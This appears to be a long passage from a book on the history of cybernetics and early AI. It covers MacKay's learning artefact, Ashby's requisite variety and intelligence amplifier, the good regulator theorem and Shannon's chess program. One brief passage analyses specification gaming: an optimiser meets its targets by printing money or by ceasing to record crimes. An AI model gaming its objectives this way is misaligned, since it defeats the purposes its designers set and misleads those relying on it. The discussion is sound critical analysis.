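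MacKay saw parallels in such a mechanism to characteristically human activities, including the weighing of evidence, "prejudiced or otherwise". The invented rule can show what prejudiced weighing might mean. If each failure multiplied a word's weight by 0.9, failures would count for less than successes. After ten successes, "supper" would have to fail 26 times in a row before its chance dropped below a half.

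The signals could come from a person sitting beside the machine, as one would with a child, or the machine could extract its own corrections from a large supply of suitably coded English text. If all 5,000 keys were equally likely, "eaten my" would appear about once in 25 million words, and at one word a second a human trainer would wait about 289 days to comment on the next word. The machine would have to learn short combinations first and keep them, for the same reason that Ashby's large homeostat had to keep its partial successes. Learning from text would avoid this wait, but the text would contain only what people have written, with no examples marked as nonsense.

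MacKay thought it would be much simpler to have the machine select from a small number of basic symbols and let the words follow from those selections. Letters would be a poor choice, because the machine would have to look back nine characters to take account of "eaten my" and the space after it, and 26 letters and a space can form more than seven trillion strings of that length. A symbol for "edible" would be far more useful, because one success with "supper" would then also favour "lunch" and "apple". But the machine would first need a way to group things as edible, which is the problem of forming concepts.

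### Recognition as copying

A photocell receives light from a drawn triangle without recognising it as a triangle. For MacKay, recognition also required the artefact to respond internally by copying what it had received. Making the copy changes the artefact's internal representation of how things are, and MacKay regarded this act as equivalent to naming the thing.

Suppose, for example, that the artefact can perform a few elementary acts inside itself, such as "go straight" and "turn", and can compare the path they trace with the incoming shape. The difference between the two is an error, and the artefact keeps changing its acts until the error disappears. Recognition is then itself a goal-seeking loop, with a match as its goal. For a triangle, the artefact will end with three straight runs and three turns that bring it back to where it began.

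A device that compared each shape with a stored pattern would need a separate pattern for every size and angle, so ten sizes and 36 angles would require 360 patterns of one triangle. The copying artefact can use the same sequence of acts for all of them, changing only the length of the runs and the starting direction. MacKay called whatever stays the same through such changes an "invariant", and he defined the problem of abstraction as naming an invariant in the flux of things received. On this view, if an artefact always responds to triangles with the same pattern of acts, that pattern is its name for them.

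The artefact could also discover new invariants statistically. If a certain combination of acts keeps succeeding, the artefact can begin to treat it as a single act with its own probability. MacKay also supposed that it could form abstractions from its own abstracting. To continue the illustration, an artefact that already copies triangles, squares and pentagons might detect that in all three cases it goes straight, turns, and repeats this until the path closes. It would then have formed a concept of a polygon by monitoring its own responses. This is a much fuller kind of self-monitoring than the tortoise's dance in front of the mirror.

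The account works very well for shapes, but it is less clear what an artefact would copy when it recognised a smell or an insult. The search for useful combinations might also take far too long, since twenty elementary acts can form about ten trillion sequences of ten. The artefact would have to build long sequences from short ones that had already proved useful.

### Goals that the artefact sets

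If success can change the probabilities of words and concepts, it can also change the probabilities of goals. MacKay claimed that his artefact could form and change its own purposes, "either spontaneously or according to its experience".

A hypothetical artefact runs on a battery and moves about a room. A lower loop steers it to whichever place is its current goal. An upper loop monitors the battery and raises or lowers the probability of choosing each place according to whether going there leads to a recharge. The north wall has a socket, and for weeks the artefact usually goes there. When the socket fails, the upper loop lowers the probability of choosing the north wall, and the artefact tries other places. One day it chooses the window at random, sunlight falls on a solar cell in its shell, and the battery charges. The upper loop then raises the probability of choosing the window, so the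 artefact often goes there. Its designer did not set this goal and may not have noticed the window.

The artefact at the window has replaced its own goal, which neither the homeostat nor Theseus could do. H. Martyn Cundy, who sent written comments on MacKay's talk, objected that such machines can seek only a goal that someone has chosen for them, or one of several such goals if they contain a random element. He argued that man makes the machine, decides its laws, and is the source of whatever purpose it shows. He saw no difference in principle between such a machine and a recording of everything a real person did, played back.

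MacKay replied that a recording could not hold a conversation, because Cundy would be disappointed to get an old answer to some other question. He was right, but his reply does not answer the first part of the objection. In the example, the designer chose a charged battery as the standard of success. Another loop could revise that standard too, but it would need a standard of its own, and in any artefact with a limited number of levels the highest standard has to come from somewhere else.

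Cundy still claimed too much. An artefact that can represent any place in the room can make any of them its goal, so nobody had to choose the window in advance. An animal's highest standards also come from outside it, since Ashby had attributed an animal's limits to natural selection. If a purpose that came from outside could not be one's own, the cat would have no purposes of its own either. MacKay's design makes it possible to say which goals came from the designer and which came from the artefact's own history.

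### Reasonable choices that nobody can predict

MacKay's test can be applied to two identical copies of the word machine, each with its own physical source of randomness. Both have just printed "eaten my", and both give "supper" a probability of 3/11 and each of the other four words 2/11. The probability that they print the same word next is (3/11)² + 4 × (2/11)², or about 21 per cent, so they will probably print different words. After that they will receive different signals of success, adjust different weights and end up with different habits.

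MacKay claimed that an artefact's choices could be "statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable in principle". If the weights did not change, "supper" would come up about 300 times in 1,100 trials and each of the other words about 200 times. An observer could predict those totals well but not which word would come next.

Whether this is true "in principle" depends on where the randomness comes from. A printed table of random numbers like Ashby's would not be enough, because two copies of the machine using the same page would always behave identically. The claim holds only if the source is something like radioactive decay, which is random according to quantum mechanics. MacKay thought the physiology of his day gave little support to the view that a brain's activity can be predicted for long, even in principle, but he did not claim to have proved otherwise.

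In his reply to another commentator, R. J. C. Harris, MacKay said he suspected that analysing a personality, one's own or someone else's, always disturbs it. He developed a related point in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", a paper of 1958 that he revised for the journal *Mind* in 1960. Suppose a man's brain is determinate, and an observer who knows its full state calculates that the man will choose tea. If the observer says nothing, he may well be right. But if he tells the man and the man believes him, the brain is no longer in the state on which the calculation was based. The observer could try to allow for the effect of being believed, but then the forecast would be correct only if the man believed it, so the man would not be mistaken if he refused to believe it.

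This argument does not depend on randomness, and it would apply equally to a determinate artefact that could take in forecasts about itself. It shows only that the chooser need not accept any forecast of his choice as already settled. It leaves open whether an observer who kept the forecast from him would predict the choice correctly.

MacKay also described randomness as "the element responsible for the interest and creativeness" of the artificial personality. In the Victoria Institute's discussion, O. R. Barclay objected that the artefact had shown only one negative aspect of free will, freedom from logical constraint. MacKay answered that no observable evidence can compel us to attribute free will to an artefact or to another human being, and that an artefact could be observed to create hypotheses and innovate spontaneously.

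On randomness alone, Barclay has the stronger argument. Suppose the word machine has learned to favour words for food after "eaten my", and one day it produces "hat". The result is a good English joke, but the machine could just as easily have produced "gravel". If the trainer laughs and signals success, the machine will keep "hat", but only the trainer will have seen the joke. Randomness explains the variation, or why "hat" came up at all, but to be original the machine would have to distinguish "hat" from "gravel" for itself. That depends on its concepts and its standards of success. Originality also does not always require randomness, as the surprising moves of Shannon and Moore's Hex machine show.

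This objection applies less to MacKay's full design than to the typewriter. The artefact varies its concepts, tries them on what it receives and keeps those that match, so it has some means of judging the new ones. Randomness then helps it break old habits, while most of its creativity comes from copying and selecting.

### What a message does to its receiver

Shannon had set meaning aside, but Weaver, in *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949), thought that the technical problem of transmission overlapped with the problems of meaning and effect more than one might suspect. According to Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, people took some time to recognise that Shannon's theory might help with problems of mind and meaning, partly because of what Shannon had said about meaning. MacKay was already working on this in 1950.

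MacKay's artefact represents the meaning of anything it receives as a spread of probabilities over its possible responses. He later extended this idea to people, holding that a message's meaning lies in what it selects from the receiver's possible states of readiness. Someone in such a state is set to do certain things if certain circumstances arise. A driver who hears that the bridge is down may stay at home all week, but the message has still changed him, because he is now ready to take the ford if he has to go north.

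A small calculation comparing two messages shows what Shannon's measure leaves out. Suppose the driver would otherwise be equally likely to take either route.

| | Would take the bridge | Would take the ford | Uncertainty about his route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| After "The bridge is down" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bit |
| After "The ford is flooded" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bit |

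The two messages reduce the uncertainty by the same amount but send him in opposite directions. Their meanings differ because each selects a different state of readiness, and a number of bits can't express that difference. If he hears the news about the bridge in a language he doesn't know, the telephone line carries just as much information in Shannon's sense, but his readiness doesn't change.

If a second caller repeats that the bridge is down, the driver's readiness hardly changes, but the sentence still has its meaning. This is a reason to define meaning by the state a message selects rather than by the size of the change. A knock on the head could also alter which way he would drive, but it is not a message. In MacKay's design, a message would act by changing the artefact's representation of its surroundings, which a knock on the head does not do in any orderly way. The same sentence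 leaves a man who never drives almost unaffected, so the account must also specify whose readiness is meant. A dictionary records what words do for speakers in general, and MacKay's account would need some notion of a typical receiver to cover that.

MacKay's *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969) collects his papers on how people use and exchange information. Despite its difficulties, his approach connects information theory with purpose more closely than the feedback loop alone did. A message can change what someone is ready to do only if they have goals, so on this account nothing has meaning for a receiver without them.

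### The 1952 symposium and the question of mind

The Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association, two British philosophical societies, took up the question at their joint session in Birmingham in July 1952. The Aristotelian Society's *Men and Machines* contains the papers. MacKay gave the third paper in the symposium "Mentality in Machines", after the philosophers J. O. Wisdom and R. J. Spilsbury. As he summarised it that November, he argued that we could describe our dealings with an artefact in the language we use for persons, because anyone who could specify what its behaviour lacked would enable an engineer to supply it.

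The argument rests on the premise, which MacKay called a demonstrable fact, that to specify a behavioural test exactly is, in principle, to specify a mechanism that can pass it. As stated, this is too strong, because no machine can pass some exactly specified tests. Turing had proved in 1936, for example, that no machine can say correctly, of every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. MacKay could answer that people can't pass this test either, as far as anyone knows, so it is no test of a human mind. For a test with a limited number of questions and acceptable answers, the premise is true but trivial, because a machine could look up its answers in a list. The list would be absurdly long, since with a vocabulary of 5,000 words an examiner could type nearly 10^37 different ten-word strings.

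MacKay gave the old verdict of the Scottish courts, "Not proven", on whether an artefact could ever be fully human. He thought we may never understand people well enough to list everything that an artificial personality lacks, but that the obstacle would then be our knowledge of psychology, not of mechanisms. He thought it worse than folly to defend human dignity by looking for something a machine could never do.

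MacKay also disliked the joke about a mass of valves falling in love. He pointed out that nerve cells do not fall in love either, although the person they belong to does. He thought the valves should be compared with what a surgeon sees on the operating table, and the artificial personality with the human one. He was agnostic about whether an artefact could be conscious. He argued that it could pass any test for consciousness that we can put into words, but that we cannot deduce that something is conscious from its behaving as if it were, whether it is an artefact or another person.

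Gordon Barnes doubted that we would intuitively believe in the artefact's personality if we knew that it consisted of valves and wires. He also imagined a series of machines of decreasing complexity, from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat and finally a cork bobbing on water. He argued that one must either credit the cork with a mind or say where in the series mind begins. MacKay replied that we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without saying at which hair a beard begins, and he asked why the material of a body should be relevant. The beard analogy is a good answer to the demand for a dividing line, but MacKay had not said what increases between the cork and the artefact, as the amount of hair does between a clean-shaven man and a bearded one. His own design suggests that it is the number of levels at which a thing monitors and alters its own activity.

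These replies rested on MacKay's view that the physical account of a brain and the personal account of a decision are complementary. In the same way, one can describe a sum on a blackboard completely in terms of chalk or completely in terms of algebra. Both descriptions can be true, and neither leaves a gap for the other to fill. On this view, a man cannot escape responsibility by showing that his act had a physical cause. His responsibility depends on whether the act was the outcome of his decision, and the physical account may simply describe the process of deciding.

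Cundy raised an argument taken from C. S. Lewis, who had quoted J. B. S. Haldane. If the motions of atoms wholly determine my thoughts, I have no reason to think my beliefs true, including the belief that I have atoms in my brain. MacKay answered that even a determinate computer's conclusions are not the "product" of its electric currents in the relevant sense. Showing that they follow requires mathematics, and he thought it as senseless to call reason mechanical as to call algebra chalky. He was right that a physical cause does not make a conclusion invalid. But a badly wired computer that prints 2 + 2 = 5 also obeys the laws of electricity, so MacKay still needed to explain why the currents in a good one produce correct arithmetic. For the computer the explanation is its designer, and for MacKay's artefact it would be the signals of success that had shaped its responses.

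C. D. Curling asked how we can tell whether two descriptions are complementary or contradictory. MacKay agreed that this was the real problem and did not claim to have solved it. In his later *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, he held that it is a mistake to say that brains or computers think, since it is people who think. He still left open the main question of whether a mechanism with a random element, which experimented internally instead of following rules, could embody a conscious agent.

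## Ashby's information argument: what a regulator needs and what a machine can add to its design

MacKay's artefact got its novelty from randomness and its highest standard of success from its designer. Ashby had been working on two narrower questions that he could treat with arithmetic: how much a machine must be able to do in order to hold something steady, and whether it can show more design than its designer put into it.

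### A game at a table

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, approached the first question through a game. A disturbance, D, picks a row of a table. The regulator, R, sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. The web page *Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety* gives this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

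If R's goal is *a*, it answers row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and D cannot prevent that outcome. R could also hold the outcome at *b* or *c*. Someone else can therefore choose any of the three outcomes and have R produce it every time, which is why Ashby held that perfect regulation makes perfect control possible.

Now give D eight rows and R only two columns, with no letter repeated within a column.

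| D's row | α | β | R's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e | α | a |
| 2 | b | f | α | b |
| 3 | c | g | α | c |
| 4 | d | h | α | d |
| 5 | e | a | β | a |
| 6 | f | b | β | b |
| 7 | g | c | β | c |
| 8 | h | d | β | d |

R can reduce the outcomes to four letters but no fewer, because it has to answer at least four of the eight rows with the same column, and four rows of one column contain four different letters. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states of a thing, or the logarithm of that number. In logarithms, D has 3 bits of variety and R has 1, so by the law of requisite variety at least 2 bits remain in the outcome. R would need eight columns to hold the outcome at a single letter.

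The law sets a minimum, but with some tables R cannot reach it. If the β column held eight new letters, *i* to *p*, there would be eight possible outcomes whatever R did.

### Disturbance, noise and correction

When some disturbances are more likely than others, Shannon's measure replaces the count:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator)

Like the game, this form requires that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. Someone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so the two together contain at least as much information as the disturbance. Subtracting H(regulator) gives the formula.

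The condition often fails, which helps the regulator. If each letter may appear twice in a column, the minimum falls by another bit. A thick wall helps a thermostat in this way, because many different outdoor conditions then produce the same temperature inside, and the thermostat has less to correct.

As well as having many responses, R must make them depend on the disturbance, and for that it needs information about the disturbance. Suppose all eight rows are equally likely and R tosses a coin to choose its column. H(regulator) is still 1 bit, but all eight letters now turn up equally often, so the outcome has 3 bits of entropy and R has removed none of the uncertainty.

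Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, wrote that he had found the law first and only then realised that it was related to Shannon's tenth theorem, on noise. Shannon had imagined an observer who compares the message sent with the message received and transmits corrections over a second channel. If a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong, the corrections amount to about 81 bits a second. This is well above the ten errors because the observer has to indicate which digits are wrong. A second channel with less capacity cannot correct all the errors. The noise corresponds to Ashby's disturbance, the corrections to the regulator's responses, and the remaining errors to the variety of the outcome. Shannon also proved that a correction channel with enough capacity can remove practically all the errors, given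 suitable coding, but Ashby's law includes no such guarantee for a regulator.

### Can a machine outplay its designer?

In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby asked whether a machine can add anything to its design. An editors' introduction to a reprint of his *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) relates this question to the argument from design, which infers that God exists partly from the supposedly self-evident principle that nothing can show more design than its maker put in. If the principle is true, no chess machine can play better than the person who built it.

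Ashby's solution was to let the machine draw on something besides its designer. A random source supplies possibilities that the designer never listed, and a test selects among them. Suppose a machine judges game positions by a rule with twenty adjustable numbers, each with eight settings. That makes 2 to the power 60 possible rules, more than a billion billion, and the designer can have examined only a handful. The machine picks settings at random, plays, and keeps those that win. It may end up with a rule that beats its designer, and he may not understand why the rule works.

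The random source does less of the work than it appears to. A machine that went through the settings in numerical order would also reach rules that nobody had examined. What neither machine could get from its designer was the results of the games. If a result is only a win or a loss, it supplies at most one bit, so singling out one rule from 2 to the power 60 takes at least sixty games, and blind trial takes enormously more. The editors give Ashby's conclusion in this form: the true designer of such a machine is the person who built it together with the environment that sends it information. That is a good answer to the principle, because it shows where the extra design comes from. (Arthur Samuel's checkers program later put the question to a practical test.)

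*The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) described a control problem that a simple machine with a random element can solve but no determinate machine with a limited number of states can.

### Intelligence as selection

By 1956 Ashby had extended the argument from chess to social and economic problems that he thought were beyond human intellect. Looking for a genius would not help much, he thought, since intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. The Romans might similarly have thought of breeding stronger slaves, when what they needed was the steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal and only a tenth of a horsepower in his muscles. An "intelligence-amplifier" of the same ratio, he wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. (The figure is a flourish. An IQ ranks a person against other people, so multiplying it by ten thousand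 has no meaning.)

To build an intelligence amplifier, Ashby had to specify what it would amplify, and he chose selection. "Nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas," he wrote. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, written in thirteen symbols from a set of fifty, takes about 73 binary digits. If each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air produces a digit whenever it bounces left or right, the air produces the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write it too, but he is just as ready to write that the sum is 2. As he learns mathematics, he stops writing the false versions and so becomes less productive and more selective.

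Ashby used the case of a stoker to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. A medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys could have said that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, yet one man shovelling coal keeps a factory running. He does it in two stages, first using a little effort to move the coal, which then supplies the power.

Selection can also happen in two stages. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides on Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer might specify fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would then have to select a form of society that meets these conditions from all the possible forms.

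Ashby's mechanism for this was a general form of the one in the homeostat, in which a selector keeps disturbing the system until the conditions hold. A critic could object that the disturbances also come from the designer, since he built the selector. Ashby's remedy was to connect the selector to a noisy vacuum tube.

This answers the claim that the machine can do no more than its designer, but the designer still sets the test. Ashby accepted this because he saw choosing what we want as the human part of the job. But a test can leave out things the designer cares about. A government could meet the income condition by printing money until £500 bought only a loaf of bread, and the crime condition by ceasing to record crimes. A machine that searches a vast range of societies is more likely to find such solutions than a committee that considers five. The amplifier therefore makes a mistake in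 the test more dangerous, and nothing in its design would detect one.

### The cost of the search

Ashby spent the second half of the paper on the objection that such a search would take too long. He used chess as his example, with ten men on each side and about six moves for each man. To look two moves ahead for both players, he multiplied the possibilities as if all ten men moved at every turn. This gave him 6 to the power 40 sequences, which would take a machine nearly a billion billion years to search at a million sequences a second. But a chess player moves only one man at a time, so he has about 60 choices a turn. That makes about 13 million sequences, which the same machine would search in 13 seconds.

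Blind search is still hopeless when looking further ahead. By the corrected count, searching ten moves ahead for each player would take about 10^22 years. An economic policy also involves setting many quantities at once, as in Ashby's example with chessmen.

One of Ashby's replies was to search a model instead of the real thing. Leverrier and Adams did this when they located Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The amplifier would badly need a model, because if its selector were coupled directly to a real economy, every bad policy it tried would affect real people.

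He also pointed out that the possibilities are seldom independent. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 ways (three directions and three rotations for each), but joined in a chair they can move in only six. In many problems a small change in the settings produces a small change in the result, so a searcher can sample a few settings and move towards those that do better. Aircraft designers can usually work like this, except near critical speeds. In chess, moving a rook by one square can change the result completely, and Ashby thought this made the game a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

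Knowledge of similar problems also shortens the search. In Ashby's example, a searcher who moves at random over a board of good and bad squares needs about 3.6 trials to hit a good one, but about 2.4 if he knows that the good squares lie in certain quarters of the board.

His most powerful remedy was to find the parts of the answer separately, as he had proposed for large homeostats. With a thousand components and a hundred possibilities for each, this cuts the number of tests from 10^2000 to 100,000, which take a little over a day at one a second. The best case is when each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, as in twenty questions.

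These replies show that the search need not be impossible. Whether it would be feasible for an economy depends on how far an economy divides into separate parts, which Ashby admitted nobody had explored adequately. The replies also change the machine, because each one adds knowledge about the problem, from a designer or from earlier trials. The more the machine relies on such knowledge, the less it relies on random search.

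### Shannon's warning

According to the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the amplifier paper appeared in *Automata Studies*, a volume Shannon edited with the mathematician John McCarthy. The same year, Shannon warned in *The Bandwagon* (1956) that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He listed biology, psychology, economics and the theory of organisation among the fields where people were applying it. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful there, but wrote that establishing this "is not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". The core of the theory is deductive mathematics, but finding out whether a person behaves like an ideal decoder requires experiments.

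Shannon named nobody, and his criticism does not affect the law of requisite variety, which is a theorem that holds for any regulator that meets its condition. But experiments must determine whether a particular brain or government meets that condition, and on that question his warning does apply to Ashby.

It applies more strongly to the amplifier. In the telephone example, the secretary's selection is more than fifteen times the size of her employer's, but looking up a name in an alphabetical list doesn't require more intelligence than judging which plumber to trust. Bits measure how far someone has narrowed a set of possibilities, not how hard it was to tell the right one from the rest. Ashby had said he was not inquiring into the "real" nature of intelligence, only into how to get answers. That protects his definition, but it also means that amplifying selection doesn't necessarily amplify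 what most people mean by intelligence.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1956 a model was one way to shorten a search. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, declared a model necessary for good regulation in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* reprints a definition that describes this as a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, because the regulator must correspond in structure to what it regulates as well as have enough responses.

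Conant and Ashby first distinguished two kinds of regulation. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat. This is control by error, as in a thermostat, and it always lets some of the disturbance through because the blood has to cool before the body responds. But the cow's skin also senses icy air, and its blood temperature then rises without falling first. This is control by cause, which can in principle be perfect. Conant and Ashby called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", though this kind of negative feedback had defined teleological behaviour in 1943.

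Their theorem concerns the events in a system, the regulator's responses, and the outcomes that the two produce. They counted regulation as successful when it made the entropy of the outcomes, Shannon's H, as low as possible. This measure ignores which outcomes are good, so a room stuck at 45 degrees counts as a success because its entropy is zero. The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same event in the system.

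The proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in a way that makes a room warm and sometimes in a way that makes it cold, and that over all events the room is warm 60 per cent of the time. The entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bit. If the regulator replaces some of the responses that make the room cold with ones that make it warm, so that the room is warm 70 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.88 bit. A regulator whose responses to the same event have different outcomes therefore cannot be one of the best. If two responses to the same event have the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without changing the entropy. That leaves one response for each event, and Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping".

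The title claims more than this. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called them all "unnecessarily complex". John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called theirs perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". People who make a model usually try to reconstruct how a system works, but the theorem does not require this. If one column of Ashby's table contained nothing but *a*, the best regulator would play that column every time. It would satisfy the theorem, since it gives the same response to the same event, but it would contain no information about the system. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* judges the result correct but trivial, which seems fair.

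The theorem also lets the regulator respond to exactly what is happening in the system. A regulator with full information has little use for a model, but one with partial information might need a model to infer the rest. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. Conant and Ashby's own proof deals with neither learning nor anything inside the regulator. It therefore does not support their conclusion that a brain must learn by forming models if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently, which they thought had founded a "theoretical neurology".

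### Replacements for the theorem

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having a model, and gave up the idea that the regulator is itself a model. The observer chooses a set of good states, and a machine is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within that set forever.

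A thermostat shows how the interpretation works. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, so the temperature cycles from 19 up to 21 and back. The heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20, so the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as they should. If the room is at 19 or 20, a minute of heating brings it to 20 or 21. If the thermometer then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and 21 is among the temperatures that "off" allows.

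This works for every good regulator, without the exceptions that Conant and Ashby had to make, but some of the models are empty. An observer can credit a doorstop with a belief about the door it regulates, but the doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure this difference, and they reject the advice that designers should always begin by building a model. They also hold that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the machine, which recalls the 1943 phrase "may be interpreted". They add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the machine, even though the choice of interpretation is not.

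Other recent work tries to recover a model from a machine's behavior. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices. Success at a single goal, like the thermostat's, would not be enough to guarantee such a model.

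The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 35 per cent of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to pull the lever twenty times, but first to choose a goal by moving left for "the door opens at most *k* times" or right for "the door opens more than *k* times". A perfect agent goes right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, because those results are more likely. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the agent acts as if the door opens between 6 and 7 times in 20, or 30 to 35 per cent of the time. More pulls give a closer estimate, and the experimenter can repeat the procedure for every action and every place.

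That proof assumed a determinate agent that can see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as its chance of success is always more than half the best possible. Below that standard, it could toss a coin for its first move in every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that, at least for a determinate agent, much simpler goals with only two alternatives each are enough.

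Cifuentes points out an odd consequence of the extension to agents with a partial view. Even an agent to which every place looks the same must have the right probabilities, because the bets are about what really happens, not what the agent sees. After its first move, it can wander at random and may win without ever finding out that it has won. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be its best strategy.

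## Chess and checkers programs, and the dispute between Wiener and Samuel

Ashby had argued that a machine could outplay its designer. By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program that he said could learn to play better than he could. Within a year he and Wiener were arguing in the journal *Science* about what such programs show.

Their argument depends on how a goal gets into a program. A torpedo that steers by sound receives signals from the ship throughout the chase, but a chess program choosing its opening move receives no signal from a checkmate forty moves away. The program needs something it can calculate now, and Shannon (1950) worked out what that could be in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*.

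### A goal written as a formula

Shannon chose chess because its allowed moves and its goal are sharply defined. People also generally thought that good chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

In principle a machine can play perfectly without any estimate of who is ahead. It could follow every line of play to the end and work backwards to see which moves force a win. But a typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty moves by each side give 10^120. At one line per microsecond, choosing the first move would take about 10^106 years. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but a large understatement.)

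At the other extreme, a machine could pick legal moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually checkmated it within four or five moves. He printed one of the games to illustrate "the utter purposelessness of random play".

To give the program a direction, he proposed a formula that scores any position from White's side:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m

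Each letter stands for White's number of something minus Black's. The first six are for kings (k), queens (q), rooks (r), bishops (b), knights (n) and pawns (p). The next three are for doubled (d), backward (s) and isolated (i) pawns, which are usually weak. (An isolated pawn has no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring column.) The last, m, is for legal moves.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The letters name the columns of the board and the numbers name the rows, counting from White's side.

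| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 17 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +1.8 |

White is ahead by a little less than two pawns. The real goal, checkmate, enters the formula only through the king's weight of 200, which is larger than all the other terms combined. The other terms are signs that a side is likely to win. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

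Black's pawn on a7 shows how such a sign can mislead. Black loses half a point for it because it is isolated. But White has no pawn that could stop it from reaching the far side of the board and becoming a queen, so chess players would count it as an asset. Shannon listed these "passed" pawns among the terms that a fuller formula should include, and he meant the formula for the middle of the game, when more pieces are on the board. A program that maximises this score is playing for checkmate only to the extent that the score rises with its chances of checkmate.

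### Assuming the best reply

A program that chose the move with the highest immediate score would play badly. If White's queen takes a protected pawn, White gains a point but ends up eight points worse off when Black recaptures. Shannon's program was therefore to use the minimax rule, which scores each of White's moves by the Black reply that leaves White with the lowest score, and selects the move for which that lowest score is highest.

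In Shannon's example White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The rule ignores the possibility that one of the other moves might have won a queen if Black had blundered. To look further ahead, the program scores the positions at the end of every line of play and works back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

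Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a microsecond each. A search to a fixed depth may also end halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side seems to be a queen ahead. Shannon wanted the program to follow captures and checks until the position was quiet, and to skip pointless lines. Human experts also searched selectively. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to analyse a position aloud, the master considered only 44 positions before deciding.

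Shannon's program would always make the same move in the same position, so an opponent who beat it once could win every later game by repeating the same moves. Shannon suggested that it choose at random among moves of nearly equal value, which would make its next move harder to predict without changing its goal. He also pointed out that anyone could change its style by changing the weights, for example by increasing the one for weak pawns.

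The program's chief weakness, Shannon wrote, was that "the machine will not learn by mistakes". He imagined a higher-level program that would change the terms and weights according to the results of past games, but thought the methods proposed so far were not very practical. He also thought the machine might well outplay its designer if both had equal time for each move. The designer could in principle calculate every move the machine would make, and so play just as well, but the calculation would take him far too long.

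### Samuel's first method: remembering positions

Samuel worked on game-playing programs in his spare time. His first checkers program ran in 1952. In 1955 he finished one that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways of learning. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning, though he estimated that exploring every possible game would still take about 10^21 centuries.

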